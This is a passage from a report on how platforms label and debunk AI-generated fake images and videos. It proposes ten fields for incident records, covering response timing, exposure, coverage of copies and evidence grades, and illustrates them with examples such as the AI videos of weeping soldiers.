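CONVEX can't show what share of all AI fakes receives a note, because a post enters the dataset only after somebody proposes one. If users overlook AI images with small audiences but notice those seen by millions, the dataset will also contain too few unpopular fakes and exaggerate how often AI fakes go viral. Deleted posts are missing as well.

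### AI labels on four platforms

A platform can add an AI label without waiting for a volunteer. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to build machine-readable marks into what their AI tools generate, with four extra months to comply for tools already on the market. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deceptive media as one way large platforms can reduce risk, but doesn't require them to use it.

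Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how this works on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In late August they collected 10,722 posts by searching for words about public risks, such as "war" and "flood", and words about AI. Three of the researchers classified a random sample of 500. Their definition of deepfake included realistic fake events and places as well as people.

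Of the 400 posts found through risk-related words, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the real labeling rate for such searches could be between about 20% and 48%. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views.

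Labels were more common on posts found through words like "deepfake" and "madewithai". People who advertise that a video is AI-made are presumably more willing to label it, and less likely to remove the marks that let a platform detect it. AI labels may therefore be most common on the fakes least likely to deceive anyone. Experiments have found that labelling some AI images can make unlabelled falsehoods more believable, so labelling only a small share of fakes could itself do some harm.

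The second test was more favourable to the platforms. The team made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them without trying to hide their origin. Fifteen carried marks that free tools could detect.

| Platform | Uploads labelled within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| All | 36 of 59 (61%) |

These uploads all came from one new account per platform on one day, so the ranking of platforms is less reliable than the overall result. Platforms missed many files whose marks were intact, including some made with other platforms' tools.

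Viewers can miss a label on a post. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible, and the rest appeared in a description that takes one or two clicks to open. Even visible labels can go unnoticed. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI videos of American service members during the 2026 war with Iran, with 29.6 million views between them. Some of the videos had labels, but commenters didn't seem to realise the soldiers were fake.

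The audit also helps explain why coverage of copies is poor. When the researchers downloaded their own uploads, most of the original marks were gone. Someone who saves a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore be uploading a file that is no longer marked as AI-generated.

One widely shared fake shows a weeping young man who says he is a Ukrainian conscript and doesn't want to die. According to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026), the video had been online since 2025 and probably used the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. Lead Stories published its debunk on 31 August 2026 because the clip was still circulating on X. Four weeks later, Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) reported the clip in a compilation on Facebook. A database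 with one entry per fake would count it as corrected after the first debunk, even though people were still watching copies with no correction attached.

### A debunk with 284 million views

Corrections occasionally draw a larger audience than the fakes they address. In July 2026 a video spread that showed a lorry tilting over on an Egyptian highway after its tyres burst, and a second driver pulling alongside to hold it up with his own vehicle. Rudaw, a Kurdish media network, published a video on Facebook explaining that AI had generated the blowout. Rudaw said the correction drew nearly 284 million views in under 24 hours, more than any other Facebook video that year.

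If the original had fewer views than that, the audience ratio was above 100%. Rudaw reports only that millions of people shared the original, so even the ratio is unknown. The same person may also have watched several times, so there may have been fewer viewers than views.

It is even harder to work out how many people who saw the original also saw the debunk. Suppose, generously, that each of the debunk's 284 million views came from a different person. Facebook has about three billion monthly users, so if it had shown the debunk to them at random, about one in ten viewers of the original would have seen it. The real share was probably higher, because recommendation systems tend to show similar videos to the same people, but the published figures don't rule out a much lower one.

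Most viewers probably found the debunk through Facebook's recommendations rather than friends' shares, since it had about 284,000 shares, or one for every thousand views. Rudaw has said that many viewers in its earlier record audiences were not followers and that platforms' algorithms had sent them. Someone who had never seen the original fake could have watched the debunk's dramatic opening, scrolled on before the explanation, and left with a new false belief.

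The correction viewers needed was also unusual, because the rescue was real. Al Bawaba's *Real or AI?* (2026) identifies the second driver as Emad, from Damietta, who confirmed that the incident had happened and said that only the first part of the video was AI-generated. One commenter dismissed the clip as "artificial nonsense". A viewer who drew the same conclusion from a debunk would have gone from wrongly believing that all the footage was real to wrongly believing that the rescue was fake.

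The case shows that a debunk can reach an enormous audience if a platform recommends it. It gives little reason to expect the same for a political fake, because this video showed an exciting rescue, hardly anyone had a motive to defend it, and believing it did little harm. Meta could measure how much the two audiences overlapped by counting the accounts that played the original and later watched the debunk long enough to see its verdict.

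## What an incident record could contain

Anyone judging a response to a fake needs to know when the response came, how many people had already seen the fake, and whether those people saw the correction. A database that records only whether somebody responded contains none of this information. Replacing that field with ten others would help, although some of them need data that only platforms hold, and for many fakes the right entry will be "unknown".

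### Published templates

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a record with 30 fields, four of which hold confidential details about the submission. The record is designed mainly for failures in telecoms and energy networks, and includes fields for severity, causes and eight kinds of harm. Agarwal and Nene counted seven of the 26 public fields in the AI Incident Database and 18 in AIAAIC. No field in the proposed record covers what anybody did about the incident or whether it worked.

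Two ideas from Sidhu and colleagues suit misinformation better. In their template, a reporter files an initial report and later adds follow-ups and a final report under the same number. The reporter also marks each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Both ideas help with fakes, because a reliable view count or a victim's loss may not be known until weeks after the first news article.

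But the template is designed for AI systems that malfunction. It defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. An image generator that produces a fake on request is already functioning normally, so for a fake, the useful end date is the day people stopped seeing it.

An editor also has to decide what one record covers. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Misinformation During Middle East Conflict* puts the AI fakes that both sides spread during the 2026 war with Iran into a single entry. It describes them as "widely viewed" without a number, and mentions only in passing that X had responded by moving to suspend revenue payments for AI-generated conflict videos. No single date or view count could describe so many fakes. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats count as one incident or many. For judging responses, the most practical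 unit is one fake with all its copies, or one group of accounts that post the same kind of fake.

### Ten fields

The set of fields in this table is a new proposal that no database has adopted. Researchers have already published most of the measures, as the last column shows, but mainly as study results rather than database entries.

| Field | What to enter | Who can fill it | Published precedent |
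|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Who acted, what they did, and when it began and ended | Outsiders, if the response is public | Popchanovska and colleagues' list of response types |
| Time to response | Time the response became visible − time of the first known post | Outsiders, usually as an estimate | Wu and colleagues, for community notes |
| Exposure | Views before the response, and views in the week after it | Outsiders, if somebody saved the counts in time | Slaughter and colleagues |
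| Coverage of copies | Copies with a response ÷ copies found, also weighted by views | Outsiders, for the copies they can find | Wack and colleagues, for election stories |
| Audience ratio and overlap | People who saw the correction ÷ people who saw the fake; share of the fake's viewers who saw both | Platforms | Guess and colleagues, for overlap |
| Lifetime reduction | Share of all views prevented, as a range, with the method | Platforms; outsiders roughly | Slaughter and colleagues |
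| Belief | What a survey or experiment found, who took part and when | Anyone who can pay for a survey | Wittenberg and colleagues, among others |
| Damage | Money lost, injuries or police call-outs, with the source | Victims, banks, police | Sidhu and colleagues, for economic damage |
| Recurrence | When the fake or its operator next appeared | Outsiders who keep searching | New |
| Evidence grade | How well the evidence shows that the response reduced harm | Whoever completes the record | New |

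Any field can be marked "unknown", which a database must store differently from zero. Otherwise, a fake whose harm nobody investigated would look the same as one that caused no harm.

### Recording the response and its timing

The main problem with the first field is that many responses are invisible. In October 2026, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* described a test in which two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos to the platforms. YouTube's only rule on climate misinformation stops advertising on a video, but its reporting page lists only removal and age restriction as outcomes, so a person who reports a video can't tell whether YouTube acted. TikTok mostly demoted the few videos it restricted, which left them online. An entry of "no response" should therefore mean only that nobody could see one.

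The field should also record whether a person or an AI system wrote a correction, as Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* now does for X as a whole. If AI-written notes work better or worse than human-written ones, an evaluator will need to separate them.

An incident record needs an end date for each response because the response may not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, and found that 13,202 of them (30.2%) later disappeared as more ratings came in. An editor who checked each note only on the day it appeared would have missed this.

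Time to response is easy to calculate but depends on finding the first post. An editor who finds only a copy from Tuesday, when the original went up on Sunday, will make the response look two days faster than it was. Where possible, the record should split the delay in two:

time to response = (first alert − first post) + (response − first alert)

An incident record could list separately when a platform noticed a fake and when it removed it, because being slow to notice is a different problem from being slow to decide. Outsiders can often date the first public alert, such as a reply that calls a video fake, but only the platform knows when its staff saw that alert.

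### Counting views, copies and audiences

Somebody has to save a post's view count when the response appears, because the counter shows only a running total. Someone who checks a month later can't tell how many views came before the correction, and a deleted post shows no count at all. Fact-checkers could solve much of this by saving a dated screenshot when they publish and another a week later, though the counts would still measure views rather than the number of people who saw the post.

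The share of copies labelled can look better when an editor searches less. Suppose a fake has 20 copies and the platform has labelled only the two most famous. An editor who finds only those two will record 100% coverage, while one who finds all 20 will record 10%. The entry should therefore include the number of copies found and how the editor searched. Weighting by views makes the figure less sensitive to the search. If the two famous copies drew 90% of the views, the weighted figure would be 90% for the editor who found all 20 copies and 100% for the one who found only two.

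The audience ratio is a poor substitute for overlap, and counting views instead of people makes it worse. Suppose a fake has a million views and its debunk has 50,000, a ratio of 5%. If viewers watched the fake twice on average, only 500,000 people saw it, and the debunk could have reached up to 10% of them. The ratio of views is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the overlap.

Platforms could calculate the overlap from their own logs. *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, July 2026) describes a plan for X to message users about posts that receive a community note. If the messages go to people who saw or interacted with the post, X must already hold most of the data for this field. It could publish how many people it messaged and how many opened the message.

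Outsiders can estimate the overlap between a fake's viewers and its debunk's viewers if enough people donate their viewing records. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) invites users to share their watch history through a University of Zurich website, because public data show what people posted but not what each person saw. The study concerns protests, but researchers could use the same method to find donors who watched a fake and check whether they later watched its debunk.

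If a fake reached 5% of users, 1,000 donors would include about 50 of its viewers, and an overlap of 5% would be only two or three people. The method would therefore be better for estimating an average over many fakes than for a record of one. People who donate their data may also watch different things from everyone else.

### Estimating the lifetime reduction

Nobody can observe the views a fake would have drawn without a response, but an editor can count the views that did come afterwards. If a response cut later views by a fraction r, the observed later views are (1 − r) times what they would have been. Putting that into the earlier formula gives one that needs only the two saved counts and a value for r:

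lifetime reduction = r × views after ÷ ((1 − r) × views before + views after)

Suppose a fake had 600,000 views before a community note and 200,000 in the week after. If the note reduced later views by 13.5%, the average Slaughter and colleagues found for notes on X, it reduced lifetime views by 3.8%. But the reduction in later views, r, varies widely between posts. If the editor thinks r could be anywhere from zero to 30%, the lifetime reduction is between zero and about 10%. The record should give that range and state that the value of r came from other posts.

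The formula doesn't work for a takedown, because r is 100% and there are no later views to count. An editor would have to estimate the views the takedown prevented from similar posts that stayed up, as Goldstein's team did for Facebook. Platforms can make a much better estimate, since they know how quickly a post was spreading in the hour before they removed it.

### Belief, damage and recurrence

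The record's entry on belief should say what the survey asked, when, and whether participants had seen the fake in their own feeds or only in an experiment. It should also give the survey's result for at least one related true claim. Comments under a post are free to collect, but commenters are a small and unusual part of the audience, and some may be automated accounts. A database could accept comments as a sign that a survey is worth running, but not as a measurement of belief.

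The damage field should record predicted damage separately from documented damage. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applied a published model of harm to 112 AI fakes that circulated in the country. It found that 46 of them (41%) had a substantive potential to contribute to specific consequences, such as financial loss, harm to health or vigilante violence, while the other 66 had little or none. Those ratings are useful for deciding which fakes to investigate, but a database that mixed them with documented losses would greatly overstate the harm. A blank field should not be treated as proof that no damage occurred, because victims may not have come forward.

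Recurrence shows whether a response stopped a fake or only one copy of it. An editor would record the date of the next appearance after the response and whether it was the same file, an altered version, or a new fake from the same operator. The entry also needs the date of the last search, because someone who searches every week will find more reappearances than someone who searches once a year. Without that date, a fake would seem to have gone away even if nobody had looked for it.

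### Grading the evidence

The evidence grade applies to the claim that a response reduced harm. It could have four levels:

- **Strong:** someone delayed or withheld the response at random and compared the results.
- **Moderate:** researchers compared the fake with similar ones that received no response.
- **Weak:** the record has counts from before and after the response, or borrows an effect from a study of other fakes.
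- **None:** the record shows only that the response happened.

An editor should grade the evidence on views, belief and damage separately, since a platform may have excellent data on views and none on the other two. Readers could easily mistake the grade for a rating of how well the response worked. A careful experiment showing that a platform's labels did nothing would earn "strong", and an excellent debunk that nobody studied would earn "none".

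### Where the data are

X publishes more data than other platforms. It updates its files of Community Notes and ratings daily and includes a history of each note's status (*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, 2025). Another file lists users' requests for notes (*COMMUNITYNOTES*, 2025). By December 2025 the files contained over 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026). Outsiders can recalculate a note's score from the published code (*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, 2025).

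An editor can use these files to date a note and find out whether it disappeared. X locks a note's status two weeks after its creation, so one check after that should be enough. The Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a search tool that a volunteer who can't program can use. The tool filters notes by date and by type, including manipulated media, and exports them to a spreadsheet. It covers about 2.18 million notes, of which 10.9% are visible to readers. A third-party site, Birdwatch Archive, began saving daily copies of the files in case X stopped publishing them. An editor could also use those copies to check whether an entry had later changed or gone missing.

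None of these files gives a post's view count. Researchers used to collect view counts through free or cheap access to platform data, but *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how that access ended. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Outsiders can still read the counter on a public post, one post at a time.

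The European Union's public database of moderation decisions, which Truong and colleagues used, is useful for comparing delays between platforms or kinds of content. But its reports don't show the post itself, so an editor can rarely find the decision about a particular fake. The database also excludes labels and community notes that don't restrict content.

Researchers can ask for more under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which has one provision for public data and another for data that platforms keep private. The European Commission opened an online portal for private data requests in November 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* reports that a group of fact-checkers and academics used both provisions. They asked six platforms for a random sample of public posts. LinkedIn supplied it, TikTok and YouTube gave access to search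 tools that can't produce a random sample, and X refused, saying the project didn't meet the law's requirements. In January 2026 the group sent six requests for private data on what accounts earn, and it had received no reply when it published. Requests for data on how many people saw both a fake and its correction would go through the same portal, so an editor can't count on quick answers.

Platforms that sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation commit to measures such as working with fact-checkers and opening data to researchers. The Commission asked for "service-level indicators" of how well each company's policies work, and since July 2025 regulators have been able to use the Code as a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act. Earlier that year, several platforms dropped some of the Code's commitments on advertising revenue. Figures for a whole policy, such as how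 often a platform applies a label, can provide background for an incident record but can't be used as the entry for a single fake.

### Repeated audits of what people see

Records of individual fakes can't show whether people see fewer fakes overall. A platform might remove each reported video within an hour while the number of unreported ones doubles. Prevalence audits track overall exposure by repeatedly estimating what share of the content people see is false.

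For its second audit, Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched for about 100 keywords in each language on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. A language model discarded irrelevant posts, and the team then drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers judged each post, and the team calculated

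prevalence = false or misleading ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable)

The result was highest for TikTok, at 25% (margin of error 22.6% to 27.5%), up from about 20% in spring 2025. YouTube's rose from about 8.5% to 12%. The team deliberately searched subjects that attract falsehoods, and half the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, so these figures are not shares of everything on the platforms. The change between two audits is more useful to an evaluator than the level in either one, provided the keywords and methods stay the same.

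The audit also measured AI fakes for the first time. On TikTok, 25% of the relevant posts were false and 24% of those contained AI-generated images or video, so about 6% of the relevant posts were AI fakes. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of AI fakes had a visible label from the platform or the creator. The sample favours posts with many views, so this figure is closer to the share of views of AI fakes that went to labelled posts than to the share of AI fakes with a label.

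Science Feedback gives labelling figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels on other platforms. These are probably shares of all the AI fakes in the sample, not each platform's own labelling rate, because they add up to roughly the overall rate of 16.5%. They fit a total of 109 AI fakes, of which 18 had labels: 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. If those counts are right, the sample is small enough that the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%.

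An audit of this size can detect a large change but would often miss a modest one. If a new policy cut the prevalence on TikTok by a tenth, from 25% to 22.5%, the difference would be within the margin of error. An audit also could not show which policy had caused a fall, since news events change what people post too. The figures are more than a year old, and AI video changes quickly.

### A worked record

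PolitiFact's April 2026 investigation of AI videos of weeping American service members can fill part of such a record. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, named seven Facebook pages, three TikTok accounts and one YouTube channel among the sources. A yes-or-no field for whether platforms acted would be marked "yes", since all three platforms removed accounts after PolitiFact contacted them.

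| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Response | TikTok, Facebook and YouTube removed accounts by 15 April; PolitiFact published its article on 16 April; some videos already had AI labels | Known |
| Time to response | At least 7 days for the YouTube channel | Estimated |
| Exposure before the response | 29.6 million views | Estimated |
| Exposure after the response | | Unknown |
| Coverage of copies | Between 5 and 11 of the 11 accounts | Estimated |
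| Audience ratio and overlap | | Unknown |
| Lifetime reduction | | Unknown |
| Belief | People commenting on labelled videos didn't seem to realise they were fake | Comments only |
| Damage | | Unknown |
| Recurrence | | Unknown |
| Evidence grade | None | |

The seven days come from a video that the YouTube channel had posted by 8 April, a week before the channel was removed. PolitiFact doesn't give the date of the first post for the other accounts, though some dated from around the start of the war. Coverage is a range because PolitiFact doesn't give an exact number of removals. It reports that TikTok and Facebook each removed the "accounts" it had asked about and that YouTube removed "a channel", so at least five were removed. It doesn't say whether it had asked about all 11.

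The damage entry is blank. The article reports that a charity for military families said the videos heighten anxiety, and that one Facebook page linked to a website whose registered telephone number had previous connections to fraud campaigns. Neither fact shows that anybody lost money or came to harm.

An editor could roughly estimate the lifetime reduction for a single YouTube video from the platform's typical half-life. But most of the accounts were on other platforms, and nobody has published when their videos went up, so the entry for the whole group has to stay blank.

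The view count also needs a note, because two versions of the article give different totals. The version stored on 19 April gives 24.9 million views, while one stored in July gives 29.6 million, 19% more. New views seem unlikely to explain the increase, since the highest average number of views for any account rose by only 0.2%, from 465,127 to 466,192, and the lowest stayed at 628. According to both versions, the accounts PolitiFact asked about were also unavailable as of 15 April, so they could not have gained views after that.

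PolitiFact therefore probably corrected its count, for instance by adding videos it had missed. Tuquero doesn't explain the change, and accounts that PolitiFact hadn't asked about might have stayed online, so some of the increase may be new views. A record should give the later figure, mention the earlier one and mark the total as estimated. An evaluator who took the two figures as counts from before and after the takedown would wrongly conclude that the videos had drawn nearly five million views after their removal.

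Meta, TikTok and YouTube could supply most of the missing information. They know when each video was posted, how many different people watched it, how quickly its audience was growing and whether the same operators opened new accounts.

### Objections

Volunteers would do this work. A handful of people already submit most reports to the AI Incident Database, and filling in ten fields would take them far longer than filling in one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting increases the burden on those who file and receive reports, and suggest that details that are hard to assess at first could be optional or added later.

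Editors could also screen fakes before investigating them. Suppose a full record takes two hours and a quick rating of potential harm takes ten minutes. Full records for all 112 fakes in Full Fact's sample would take 224 hours. Rating all 112 and completing full records only for the 46 with substantive potential for harm would take about 111. Completing full records for a random tenth of the rest would take another 14 hours and help check whether the screening had missed anything.

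Language models could draft the entries for dates, platforms and types of response, and a person could check them. X's files already include the dates of notes. Volunteers would still have to search for copies and save view counts at the right time. A small database might sensibly include only the first three fields.

**Estimates would look more precise than they are.** A reader may copy "3.8% of views prevented" into a presentation without the words "borrowed from a study of other posts". Marking the entry as estimated helps only readers who see the mark. It would be safer to store every estimate as a range, so that the downloadable data contain "0–10%" instead of a single figure. The database should also not combine the fields into one score of harm reduced, because that would hide which parts were guesses. Someone will still take the middle of the range, but recording only "yes" is misleading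 too, because it suggests a success that nobody has measured.

**Platforms could game a speed target.** Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations set targets for how quickly they detect incidents. If regulators or journalists ranked platforms by response time, a platform could improve its rank by acting quickly on small, obvious fakes. Suppose it removes 90 fakes with 1,000 views each within an hour, and ten fakes with a million views each after three days. Its median response time is at most an hour, yet about 99% of the views went to fakes that stayed up for three days. Weighting the delay by views would reveal this, because the average would be nearly three days.

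Measuring from the first post would also stop a platform from counting its response time only from when it accepts a complaint. A platform could also improve its ranking by deleting anything doubtful, which is harder to detect. Any published ranking should therefore include the number of genuine posts removed by mistake, much as Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations to count false alarms. Platforms hold that number too, and outsiders would need to check it by sampling. The test of climate videos shows how they could do this for missed fakes. Fact-checkers confirmed that videos broke the rules, reported them, and checked the ones on YouTube for changes after 72 hours.

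**Cases in the news are unrepresentative.** This is the most serious objection, and better fields alone can't fix it. The weeping soldiers came to public attention because PolitiFact investigated them, and the same investigation prompted the removals. In a database compiled from fact-checks, nearly all the fakes will have received at least one response, since the fact-check itself is one. Full Fact describes its 112 cases as a snapshot that isn't exhaustive.

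Editors should therefore record how they found each fake, and nobody should use the database to calculate how often fakes go unanswered. Random audits are the right way to measure that. In Science Feedback's sample, which didn't depend on anyone having noticed the fakes, more than four fifths of AI fakes had no label. The database's detailed records are better suited to comparing responses to similar fakes, such as removal after a day and removal after a week, but evaluators still have to check whether journalists noticed both groups for the same reasons.
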